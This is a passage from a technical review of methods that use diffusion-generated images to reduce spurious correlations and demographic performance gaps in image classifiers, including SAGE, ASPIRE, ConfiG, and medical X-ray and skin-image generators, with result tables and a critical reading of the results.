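| ERM | 29.0 / 66.7% | 31.7 / 67.3% | 31.0 / 48.9% |
| From Fake to Real | 57.3 / 84.2% | 22.8 / 47.7% | 55.0 / 68.0% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 69.9 / 80.1% | 77.1 / 84.7% | 67.8 / 82.7% |
| LoRA | 61.5 / 84.0% | 73.5 / 83.2% | 64.5 / 82.4% |
| DreamBooth | 82.4 / 88.3% | 78.8 / 84.6% | 66.9 / 77.1% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.2 / 88.5% | 81.8 / 85.9% | 60.5 / 80.8% |
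| Group DRO | 23.5 / 65.5% | 27.2 / 75.2% | 30.5 / 50.3% |
| SELF | 25.5 / 64.2% | 45.6 / 95.4% | 0.6 / 50.5% |

Clustered DreamBooth lost only 2.3 points on CelebA compared with the original dataset, although its pictures of blond men now came from models trained on women. On Waterbirds, it lost 3.9 points and plain Stable Diffusion lost 4.7. Stable Diffusion used the same generator and prompts as before, so the more biased second stage and the change of filter could account for a loss of that size.

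The generator's ability to depict the rare group must therefore have come mostly from its original training on web images. Stable Diffusion could already depict blond men to some degree, and the photographs of blond women mainly adapted it to the framing, lighting and other characteristics of CelebA. Even the 1,387 real blond men in the full training set seem to have added little. The same approach would presumably fail for a group that the original training covered poorly.

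Clustered DreamBooth failed on UTKFace, where it lost 15.5 points and did worse than plain Stable Diffusion. The worst results were for girls, whose images Basu and colleagues generated from models fitted to boys. When they inspected the images, they found that some still showed boys and others were greyscale or unlike the dataset's portraits.

The direction of the transfer may have made these failures more harmful. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the borrowed model already represents the right class, and the prompt has to change only the spurious attribute. If the prompt fails and a waterbird stays on water, its label is still correct. On UTKFace, the class is gender, and the borrowed model has the right age but the wrong gender, so if the prompt fails, the classifier trains on a boy labelled "female".

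The effects of the contrastive loss and Group DRO varied by dataset. Without the contrastive loss, Clustered DreamBooth's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.5% to 49.6% on UTKFace, but only from 84.2% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. Replacing the last-layer stage with Group DRO gave 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Both scores are far above those of Group DRO without synthetic pretraining, but the CelebA score is 17.4 points below the score from fitting only the last layer. CelebA has so few blond men that updating the whole network apparently undid much of the pretraining.

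For Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping is simpler and reached 91.7% without rare-group images, though in a different experimental set-up. But swapping backgrounds can't turn an image of a blond woman into an image of a blond man.

### Drift from the dataset, or absorption of its bias

Images from an untuned generator tend to differ in style from the dataset. For blond men in CelebA, images from plain Stable Diffusion had a Fréchet inception distance of 92.5 from the real images, compared with 58.5 for DreamBooth and 46.9 for Clustered DreamBooth (lower is a closer match).

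Fine-tuning can't remove every difference between generated and real images. LoRA and DreamBooth, as used here, change the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise but leave the autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the image, unchanged. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passing real training photographs through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers that saw only fine detail.

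A fine-tuned generator can instead learn the bias in its training images. Fitting a separate model to each group prevents the simplest form of this, because a model that sees only waterbirds on land can't learn that waterbirds belong on water. But it can still learn whatever else the group's 56 photographs have in common, such as a few species or one type of forest. Fitting separate models also requires a group label for every training image, whereas SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, clusters images without them.

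That protection disappears when a rare group's images have to be generated with a common group's model. LoRA's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.5% to 61.5% in the severe setting, 8.4 points below plain Stable Diffusion, and it was also below plain Stable Diffusion on CelebA and UTKFace. The captions may be part of the reason. LoRA's captions used "waterbird" for pictures that all showed water, which could strengthen the association between the two that the prompt later had to overcome. DreamBooth's captions attached those pictures to [V], which Basu and colleagues could then leave out of the prompt.

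Averaged over the three datasets and both levels of bias, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with plain Stable Diffusion, 72.8% with LoRA, 76.2% with DreamBooth and 79.1% with Clustered DreamBooth. LoRA's average gain was small because it improved accuracy greatly on the original Waterbirds but reduced it on all three severely biased datasets. Before using a tuned generator for a group with very few training images, it would make sense to check how often its pictures show the requested attribute, and to compare a classifier trained on them with one trained on images from the untuned model.

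## Generating without subgroup labels: SAGE

Choosing a prompt such as "waterbird on land" requires knowing that the background is the spurious attribute. In a new dataset, that attribute could be the background, the type of camera or something nobody has thought of, so someone has to identify the rare group before generating images of it.

Training data alone can't show which features will stay reliable. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, labeling the images by bird gives the same labels as labeling them by landscape. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that finding the reliable features is impossible without extra information or a further assumption. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume.

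A common assumption is that images with the same spurious attribute have similar representations in a neural network, so clustering can find them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) applied this to ISIC, the skin-lesion collection with the coloured bandages, and clustering revealed the bandages. An ordinary classifier had an overall area under the ROC curve of 0.957 but did much worse on images without bandages.

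### From clusters to prompts

SAGE (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement), a method by Luo and colleagues, uses such clusters to decide what to generate. It computes the CLIP features of every training image and clusters them within each class. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, picks representative images and assigns every other image to one of them, so nobody has to set the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm compares all pairs of images, which is impractical for CelebA, so Luo and colleagues cluster 10,000 varied images and assign each remaining image to the nearest representative.

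Each cluster k then gets a new word t_k, which starts with the meaning of "photo". Luo and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [t_k]", training the new words at the same time. The class name is fixed, so t_k has to represent whatever else the cluster's images share. In Waterbirds, two clusters with only 25 images apiece show birds on the unusual background, and the generator can use their words to produce more images of this kind.

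Luo and colleagues checked the clusters by calculating their purity, the share of images whose background (or gender) is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. However, high purity doesn't guarantee that the clusters separate out the rare subgroups. On Waterbirds, putting each class in a single cluster would give 86%. The equivalent figure on CelebA is only 58%, so the clusters do separate men from women overall. But the remaining 1.8% amounts to about 3,300 images, and the clustered data contain only 1,569 blond men, so every blond man could be in a cluster of mostly blond women without lowering the purity below 98.2%.

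### Which clusters to enlarge

Affinity propagation can split very similar images into several clusters, which would then all count as rare. SAGE therefore merges clusters of the same class if their learned words are similar enough. The sizes of its synthetic sets imply that 39 merged groups remain on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 22 on MetaShift. It then samples the words with probability

P(t_k) = (1 / |G|) × (1 / N(G)) / Σ_G′ (1 / N(G′))

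Here G is the merged group that contains t_k, |G| is the number of words in it, N(G) is the number of training images in it, and the sum is over the merged groups of all classes. A group of 25 images is sampled 40 times as often as a group of 1,000.

SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains. With only two groups, this would balance them exactly, because each would receive as many synthetic images as the other has real ones. With more groups, the rarest can become the largest. For example, groups of 1,000, 1,000 and 25 images would get about 48, 48 and 1,929 synthetic images. Luo and colleagues also note that a cluster may be rare because of an unusual pose or lighting, so some of the new images may be unrelated to the spurious attribute.

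SAGE trains a ResNet-50 on the real and synthetic images together, then retrains its last layer on a separate synthetic set with the same number of images for each merged group. That set replaces the group-balanced validation data that last-layer retraining normally needs.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Luo and colleagues tested the two uses of synthetic images separately. The generic images in the table come from untuned Stable Diffusion, prompted with "a photo of [class]". For the last-layer results, the features come from ordinary training on real images, and the range covers three sizes of synthetic image set. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

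| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with generic images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| ERM with targeted images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM on real images, last layer refitted on synthetic ones | 84.1–88.6% | 79.5–82.6% | 62.6–73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Refitting the last layer accounts for most of the gain, up to 15.4 of the 16.3 points on Waterbirds and up to 38.0 of the 41.1 on CelebA. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks often learn the right features but weight them badly. A few hundred generated images are enough to correct the weights.

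Adding about 4,800 targeted images to the Waterbirds training set had a much smaller effect. The 4.3-point gain comes from one random seed, and ERM's worst-group accuracy on this dataset has a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs. The drop with generic images is also within that spread. The 5.2-point gain on CelebA is more convincing because ERM varies by only 0.3 points on that dataset. The mixed set also lets the classifier use the real-versus-synthetic shortcut, because most of its synthetic images come from rare clusters. The last-layer stage avoids this shortcut by using only synthetic images.

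SAGE improves results on MetaShift even though it has no cluster from which to generate the test groups. The dataset's shelf backgrounds appear only at test time. Luo and colleagues suggest that enlarging rare clusters can help even when those clusters don't match the spurious attribute, so the gain on MetaShift may come from greater variety in the training images.

### A weak baseline and an unexplained setting

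Luo and colleagues also refitted the last layer on real, group-balanced validation images. This scored 89.7% on Waterbirds, slightly better than any synthetic set, but only 62.8% on CelebA, about 20 points below the best synthetic set. They attribute part of the CelebA gap to the finer balance of their clusters.

However, 62.8% is far below what real images can achieve. The same paper's main results list 88.3% for standard last-layer retraining on CelebA. The lower figure comes from what Luo and colleagues call a single-run setup, which leaves out the usual repeated sampling and penalty on large weights. They treated the synthetic sets the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that synthetic images are better than real ones. Full SAGE is 2.6 points below the standard result, but it doesn't need the labelled images.

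The size of the synthetic set also matters.

| Waterbirds and CelebA: images per merged group | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| CelebA | 80.2% | 82.6% | 79.5% |

On MetaShift, accuracy rose from 62.6% with two images per group, which is worse than ERM, to 73.4% with six. Luo and colleagues explain in the appendix why every group gets a fixed number of images, but not how they chose that number or the threshold for merging clusters, which differs between datasets. They write that the method doesn't use the benchmarks' validation images. If they chose these settings by test accuracy, the headline results are somewhat too high, and a user without group labels might get a result several points lower.

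Other methods can depend heavily on group labels for choosing settings. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, then trains another that gives more weight to the images the first one got wrong. In results that Luo and colleagues collected, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops from 81.1% to 40.6% when the settings are chosen without group-labelled validation images. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that, without such labels, many methods that infer groups do worse than ERM on CelebA.

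Clusters can also be used to choose settings. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) divides the validation images into clusters and chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing cluster. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) does something similar with groups inferred from a trained model. SAGE could choose its set size this way, although accuracy on a cluster of 25 images would be noisy.

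### Naming the attribute with captions: ASPIRE

In *ASPIRE*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) try to describe the spurious attribute in words. A captioning model describes images that an ordinary classifier gets right, such as a dog sled in the snow. GPT-4 then lists the objects and background in each caption, leaving out the class itself, and suggests a contrasting background. For the dog sled, it might list a man, dogs and snow, and suggest a desert.

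Editing models then remove one object at a time or change the background. If the classifier no longer recognizes the dog sled without the dogs, ASPIRE flags "dogs" as a possible spurious feature. It keeps the three features flagged most often for each class, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the edited images by textual inversion, and generates more images like them.

The suspected attributes are often sensible, such as lakes and beaches for waterbirds, forests for landbirds, and "woman" for blond hair. However, the test shows only that the classifier relies on an attribute. SAGE uses GPT-4 to decide whether it should, which requires distinguishing the class from its surroundings. The attribute also has to appear in a caption, and few captions would mention a slight colour cast or the make of a scanner.

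Edits can also make the label wrong. The inpainting model removed a person's glasses along with the person, so the image would be mislabeled if its class were sunglasses. The fine-tuned generator also sometimes put the dogs back in front of the sled.

Adding ASPIRE's images to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 50.5% on CelebA. The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose training images all contain the usual spurious features, where worst-group accuracy rose from 12.6% to 50.1%. But average accuracy there also rose, from 74.3% to 96.5%, and last-layer retraining without generated images already reached an average of 95.7%. The ordinary classifier may therefore have been poorly trained, which would exaggerate the gain.

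ASPIRE doesn't need group labels to find the attribute, but Ghosh and colleagues used the labels to decide how many images to add. On every dataset except Hard ImageNet, they added as many images as the rare groups already had. They suggest searching for a suitable number when there are no labels.

### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

Misclassified training images can also reveal the attribute. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a method called Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis (SCGS). Suppose a classifier mistakes a dog on a bed for a cat. A heatmap of the parts of the image that led to this prediction should highlight the bed. SCGS keeps that region and uses Stable Diffusion to repaint everything else from the prompt "dog", which gives a new dog with the same misleading bed. Before this step, it clusters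 the mistakes within each class and samples from each cluster, so that one kind of mistake doesn't dominate.

An imprecise mask does less harm here than in Diffusion Driven Balancing, because the label doesn't change. If the heatmap also covers part of the dog, the new image contains part of a real dog and is still labelled "dog".

Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift and from 45.6% to 69.6% on CelebA. The paper's text gives the CelebA gain as 9.7 points, but its table shows 24.0. Combining SCGS with JTT gave 88.3% on Waterbirds, 78.4% on MetaShift and 82.5% on CelebA, compared with 86.4%, 66.2% and 81.5% for JTT alone.

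The heatmap explains only part of these gains. When Li and colleagues let Stable Diffusion vary the whole misclassified image, without a mask, accuracy was 73.5% on Waterbirds, 68.8% on MetaShift and 64.5% on CelebA. That is about half of the full gain on the first two datasets and nearly four fifths on CelebA. Class balance may also have helped. Their rule gives each CelebA class as many new images as 20% of the other class, which would more than double the number of blond people. A classifier trained on these data would predict "blond" more often, and so would recognize more blond men whatever the new images looked like. The fall in average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.5% is consistent with this explanation.

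SAGE's targeted images look less exceptional when compared with these results. The table compares worst-group accuracy before and after adding each method's images to ordinary training, without refitting the last layer.

| Added images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 73.2 → 77.5% | 44.6 → 49.8% |
| ASPIRE | 74.4 → 78.7% | 43.4 → 50.5% |
| SCGS | 68.8 → 77.9% | 45.6 → 69.6% |

Luo and colleagues compare full SAGE's 89.5% with ASPIRE's 78.7%, but only SAGE's figure includes the last-layer stage. The two sets of added images are about equally useful.

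SCGS also depends on the classifier misclassifying some of its training images. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues made no training errors on Waterbirds, so SCGS would have had no images to start from. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) instead takes the images on which a deliberately biased classifier has the highest loss, captions them and generates similar images from the captions. This still works if every prediction is correct, although a network that has memorized its training set may have a loss close to zero even on rare images.

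Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, avoid the problem by generating more of the common images. They train a diffusion model on the biased dataset and expect most of the waterbirds it generates to appear on water. A classifier trained only on these generated images learns the bias but can't memorize the exceptions among the real photographs. Ciranni and colleagues then run this classifier on the real training set and flag an image as an exception if the classifier gets it wrong and its loss is well above average. They use these flags as group labels for Group DRO. The generated images help find the rare group, but the final classifier in this version trains only on real images.

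### Where a teacher and a student disagree

The methods described so far need at least a few examples of the rare group or a caption that names the attribute. ConfiG, which Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) present in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, needs neither. It uses a second classifier, called the teacher, which is a large CLIP model that doesn't share the bias. The student is a much smaller network that learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the training images.

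Popp and colleagues trained the student to classify gender from portraits of young blond women and older men without blond hair, with 250 images of each. Teacher and student disagreed on 2,351 test portraits, and 96% of these showed people from groups missing from the training data, such as blond men. On SpuCo Birds, which has the same kinds of groups as Waterbirds, 94% of the disagreements were on images from missing groups, although those groups make up only half of the test set. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that an image belongs to a missing group.

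ConfiG searches for such images by adjusting Stable Diffusion's starting noise and encoded prompt to minimize

f_y(x)² + (1 − t_y(x))²

where f_y(x) and t_y(x) are the probabilities that student and teacher assign to the intended class y. If the student gives an image of a woman 20% and the teacher gives it 95%, the loss is 0.04. If the edit has failed and the image shows a man, both might give "female" 10%, and the loss is 0.82. The teacher's term keeps the label true while the student's term looks for whatever misleads the student.

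The search starts from an image of the other class. ConfiG edits a portrait of an older, dark-haired man into one of a woman, which should produce an older, dark-haired woman, one of the missing groups. This doesn't require knowing that age and hair colour are spurious, because an edit that changes only the class breaks every spurious correlation at once. The table shows how much this edit and the search each contribute to worst-group accuracy.

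| Training images | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.4% | 13.0% |
| With the search only | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| With the class edit only | 87.0% | 33.2% |
| With both (ConfiG) | 88.2% | 39.5% |
| Teacher | 91.9% | 93.8% |

On CelebA-HQ, the class edit alone accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the extra 1.2 points from the search are within the variation between runs. The search helped more on a set of sports photographs whose test locations are all new, raising average accuracy from 44.1% to 58.7%. Ordinary augmentation is a strong baseline on SpuCo Birds, where stronger crops, flips and blends of pairs of real images reached 37.2% without any generated images. Adding ConfiG's images raised this to 51.6%.

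ConfiG is limited by its teacher. On CelebA-HQ, a weaker teacher with a worst-group accuracy of 75.7% raised the student's average accuracy over groups from 83.4% to 90.2%, while the stronger teacher raised it to 95.7%. Popp and colleagues argue that CLIP is a reasonable teacher for many tasks, but a specialized field may not have a model known to be free of the bias.

A person can also act as the teacher. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, an editing model changes each training image until the student changes its prediction, and the teacher checks whether the true class has changed. For a landbird on land, adding water may be enough to make the student predict "waterbird". The teacher sees that the bird is still a landbird, so the method adds the image to the training set with its original label. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,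 Clever Hans* (2026), this is how the method fills rare groups. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) adds a version that replaces the person with clusters prepared in advance, to make the method practical for large datasets.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* compares several kinds of teacher. The student improved when the teacher was a person, an unbiased classifier or a mask of the relevant feature, but its performance fell to chance when the teacher answered at random. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the additional images. But the random teacher also filled the training set with false labels, so the experiment mainly shows how much damage false labels can do.

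## Synthetic patients for under-represented groups: histopathology, chest X-rays and skin images

Hospitals usually record a patient's sex and age, so medical projects often know which groups are rare without searching for them. But they lack labelled images, because a diagnosis takes an expert's time. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on medical images, including some without diagnoses, and used them to generate new training images. They tested the method on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In skin photographs, skin tone can become a spurious attribute if most melanoma images show light skin.

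### Sampling patients evenly

The generator receives the diagnosis as a list of numbers instead of a caption. The list can also include a property such as the hospital, the patient's sex or the skin tone. For an image without a diagnosis, Ktena and colleagues put zeros in place of the diagnosis, so the model can still learn what tissue or skin looks like. The tissue model generates patches of 96 by 96 pixels. For X-rays and skin, one model generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a second enlarges it.

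To even out the groups, they keep the original proportions of the diagnoses but make every value of the property equally likely. The classifier then minimizes

α × (average loss on real images) + (1 − α) × (average loss on generated images)

In one skin experiment, the labelled training set has 8,972 images of women and 115 of men. With α at 0.25 and equal numbers of generated images of men and women, the share of training images showing men rises from 1.3% to about 38%.

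Ktena and colleagues chose α separately for each kind of image, based on performance on validation data. In a preprint with the same title, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) use an example to explain why the best value varies. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, but half of the generated patients have it. If a sample of six real patients includes no cases, a mixture with 40% generated patients has the correct 20%. If the sample includes one case, the best generated share is only 10%, and if it includes two, adding any generated patients moves the mixture further from 20%. In their simulations, generated data became less useful as the real sample grew.

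### Results for the three kinds of image

| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labelled data | Three hospitals, 302,436 training patches | CheXpert, 201,055 training images | Hawaii and California, 16,530 cases |
| Outside test data | Another hospital, 85,054 patches | ChestX-ray14, 17,723 images | Australia, 6,639 images |
| Generator receives | Tumour label, hospital | Diagnoses only | Diagnosis, and sex, age or skin tone |
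| Generated share | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Measure | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Sensitivity for high-risk conditions |
| Relative gain on outside data | 48.5% | 5.2% | 63.5% |

All the classifiers used ordinary training (ERM). Ktena and colleagues did not compare the method with Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

**Tissue slides.** The task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The groups are hospitals, which stain their slides differently. Ktena and colleagues cut the labelled images from two of the three training hospitals to 1,000 or 100, and generated images then raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst hospital. (The text puts the narrowing at 20 percentage points, a summary table at 30.)

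The 48.5% gain at the outside hospital is relative to a classifier trained without augmentation. Compared with a classifier trained with random colour changes, the gain is only 3.2%, so colour changes alone raised accuracy by about 44%. The generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches that the baselines never used. Some of the 3.2% may come from this extra data, which a classifier could also have used for pretraining.

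The chest X-ray classifiers detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The baselines included different pretraining, random distortions and focal loss, which gives more weight to images that are harder to classify. Ktena and colleagues report that the gap in AUC between men and women fell by 44.6% on the outside data, and they also give the reduction as 0.031. If both figures describe the same comparison, the gap fell from about 0.070 to 0.039. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on CheXpert; ChestX-ray14 has no race labels.

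But this generator received no information about sex or race, so the method did nothing to balance either. The narrower gaps therefore suggest that generated X-rays can make a better training set, but they don't show that filling in missing groups helps. After pretraining, the classifier was trained on no labelled real X-rays, which rules out the real-versus-synthetic shortcut.

The experiments on skin photographs are the most direct test of balancing. Ktena and colleagues removed images of the rarer sex, skin tones or ages to make the training data more skewed, and trained a new generator on each version. The classifier distinguishes 27 conditions, and the main measure is the share of high-risk cases, such as melanoma, that it identifies correctly.

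With at most about 100 images of men, sensitivity was 27.3% higher than the baseline's on test images from the original source and 63.5% higher on the Australian images. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images shrank by 4.4 percentage points, a factor of 7.5, which implies that it fell from about five points to less than one. Oversampling improved sensitivity and narrowed the gap slightly. Combining two kinds of ordinary augmentation improved sensitivity but widened the gap. The generator had trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, so those data weren't entirely new to the method.

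Balancing the diagnoses may explain part of the gain. The journal article describes the generated set as keeping the original proportions, but in the preprint's supplement, Ktena and colleagues say they left generated images of the four most common conditions out of the skin classifier's loss. This gives more weight to rarer conditions, including the high-risk ones. A classifier trained this way may find more melanomas because it predicts melanoma more often. Overall accuracy stayed the same or improved, so any increase in false alarms can't have been severe.

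The preprint also compares this filter, which leaves out generated images of common conditions, with reweighting, which needs no generator. Giving more weight to real images of under-represented groups improved accuracy and narrowed the sex gap, but the filter usually had a considerably larger effect. The generated images therefore helped most with rare diagnoses as well as rare patients.

The filter creates another possible shortcut. None of the generated images in the loss show the four common conditions, so the network could learn to rule those conditions out when it detects the generator's artifacts. Real test images lack these artifacts, so this rule would favour the common conditions and lower sensitivity for high-risk ones. Sensitivity rose instead, so the classifier can't have relied mainly on this rule.

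### What a fairness gap hides

If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for women and stays at 70% for men, the gap halves but no one is better off. Ktena and colleagues say that their method avoids penalizing the over-represented groups, but they mostly report averages and gaps rather than a score for each group.

For the Australian skin result, those two figures make levelling down very unlikely. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities for men and women, so if it rises while the gap almost disappears, sensitivity for the worse-served sex must have risen. Sensitivity for the better-served sex can have fallen only if the original gap, about five points, was larger than the rise in the average. With a relative rise of 63.5%, this would require a baseline sensitivity below about 8% for high-risk cases.

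The same reasoning roughly holds for the X-rays. An AUC that starts at 0.5 or higher and rises by 5.2% gains at least 0.026, which is probably more than any loss to the better-served sex from the narrowing gap. With three hospitals, an average and a gap don't settle the question. Ktena and colleagues also mention that performance fell slightly when they added generated images to the less skewed skin data, but they don't say which patients this affected.

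To see the effect on individual patients, the researchers trained each type of classifier five times and counted a high-risk case as consistently missed if all five runs got it wrong. Training with generated images reduced the number of men who were consistently missed in the Australian data. But each training method caught some cases that the others missed, so a new classifier can do better for a group overall and still miss patients the old one would have caught.

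Testing outside the original hospitals matters. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps on data like the training set, but the improvement did not carry over to other data, and other clinically meaningful measures got worse. Ktena and colleagues found narrower gaps on outside data, which is more encouraging than a similar result on the original data would be.

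### A larger test with chest X-rays

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built RoentGen-v2, a chest X-ray generator whose prompts specify the patient's demographic group. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, with captions giving the patient's age, race and sex followed by the radiologist's conclusions. For each real report, they requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and obtained 565,154 usable images in total.

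They then compared ways of combining these with about 66,000 real X-rays. The table gives AUC averaged over the diagnostic labels.

| Test data | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

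Training on synthetic images first and then on real ones, as Qraitem and colleagues recommend in From Fake to Real, did best on all five datasets, although its lead over mixing the two was negligible on CheXpert. After synthetic pretraining, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match the classifier trained on all 66,000. The comparison with mixing doesn't isolate the effect of the real-versus-synthetic shortcut, because real images made up only about a tenth of the mixed set and the mixed classifier may have learned too little from them.

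A wider gap between patient groups can also be misleading, because the gap can grow even when every group improves. On PadChest, AUC rose for all eight age-and-sex groups, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.295 to 0.315. On average over the outside datasets, the gap shrank by 16%.

Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier labels as having none. Synthetic pretraining reduced the underdiagnosis gap between groups by 19.3% on average, but on MIMIC-CXR the gap between age-and-sex groups was still 0.519, down from 0.614. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest gaps between such groups, followed by those trained on the mixture, so the method with the best AUC didn't have the smallest gaps.

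Asian women in MIMIC-CXR were the only group tested whose AUC did not improve significantly. Image generation also failed most often for Asian patients. Moroianu and colleagues used existing classifiers to check each image's apparent sex, race and age, and dropped a prompt after repeated failures. The published counts imply that they dropped about 58,000 of the 156,000 prompts for Asian patients (37%), compared with fewer than 300 for any other racial group. Only 2,452 of the real training images show Asian patients. Some of the rejected images may have been adequate, since the race classifier could also be less reliable for this group.

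In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise report better classification and smaller differences between demographic groups with generated X-rays.

### Patients missing from the training data

The rarest combinations of age, sex and race in MIMIC-CXR have only 47 to 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tried to generate images of such patients using what a model learns about each attribute separately. Their generator, CompDiff, encodes age, sex and race separately from the clinical text and then combines them. It can learn about old age from one set of patients and about Asian women from another.

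They removed eight combinations from the training data, trained the generators, and compared the generated patients with real ones from the missing groups. They repeated this with eight other combinations. CompDiff's images were on average the closest to the real ones in all 16 groups, as measured by Fréchet inception distance with features learned from medical scans. Its average lead over RoentGen-v2 was 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 3.7. Its lead over FairDiffusion, which adjusts the training loss between groups, was 1.2, with a confidence interval that included zero.

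Ibrahim and colleagues report that pretraining on CompDiff's images also improved classifiers. They also suggest using the images to estimate how well an existing classifier works on a group with too few real test patients. The generated images reduced the error of these estimates for rare combinations.

### Expert review and copied patients

Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to examine 488 generated skin images each, covering eight conditions. The dermatologists judged only half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. For the generated images, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56.0% of the time, and one of their top three diagnoses matched it 67.7% of the time. In a separate review of 789 real images by 101 dermatologists, the figures were 54.0% and 67.1%.

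The similar scores suggest that the usable images show the intended conditions about as clearly as real photographs do. But different dermatologists reviewed the two sets, and Ktena and colleagues don't report how many real photographs were unusable. The reviewers also assessed only the diagnosis, so the exercise doesn't show whether images meant to depict men or people with dark skin did so.

In the CompDiff reader study, two radiologists rated generated X-rays of rare groups, the combinations missing in training, without knowing which of three systems had produced each image. They gave CompDiff the highest average scores for realistic anatomy and agreement with the radiology report, and most often chose its images as the most realistic.

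A generator may also reproduce a patient from its training data, which would violate the patient's privacy. The risk is greatest for rare conditions. The skin dataset has fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and experts were highly confident of the diagnosis in only five. Ktena and colleagues show several generated melanomas beside the training images closest to them in pixel values. They do not report how often the generator copies, and a pixel comparison can miss a copy that is shifted, mirrored or recoloured. They list memorization of rare conditions as an unsolved problem and do not claim that the images protect privacy.

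Ibrahim and colleagues measured authenticity, which compares a generated image's distance from the nearest real image with the usual distance between neighbouring real images. All three generators scored at least 0.76. On the usual definition, this means that up to 24% of a generator's images were closer to a real image than that image was to its nearest real neighbour. Anyone publishing a synthetic dataset should check such images first, although their closeness doesn't prove that the generator copied a patient, because many chest X-rays look alike.

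## Causal counterfactuals of chest X-rays

Changing one fact about a patient can change others. A pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) compresses the lung, so an X-ray edited to remove the fluid should also show a larger lung. It shouldn't show a younger patient, even though patients without effusions are younger on average. Distinguishing these cases requires a causal model.

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), a different group from the developers of CompDiff, tested whether such a model produces better training images. They call any edited real X-ray an image counterfactual, and reserve "causal counterfactual" for edits that follow from an explicit causal model.

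### One patient in three steps

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Ibrahim and colleagues assume that age affects effusion and that both affect lung volume. With invented numbers, and lung volume in litres, such a model might be

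effusion = 1 if u_e < P(age), otherwise 0

volume = 6.5 − 0.02 × age − 1.0 × effusion + u_v

X-ray = f(age, effusion, volume, sex, u_x)

Here P(age) is the probability of an effusion at a given age, say 50% at 70 and 30% at 40, and u_e is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has an effusion and a lung volume of 3.6 litres. Working out what her X-ray would look like without the effusion takes three steps:

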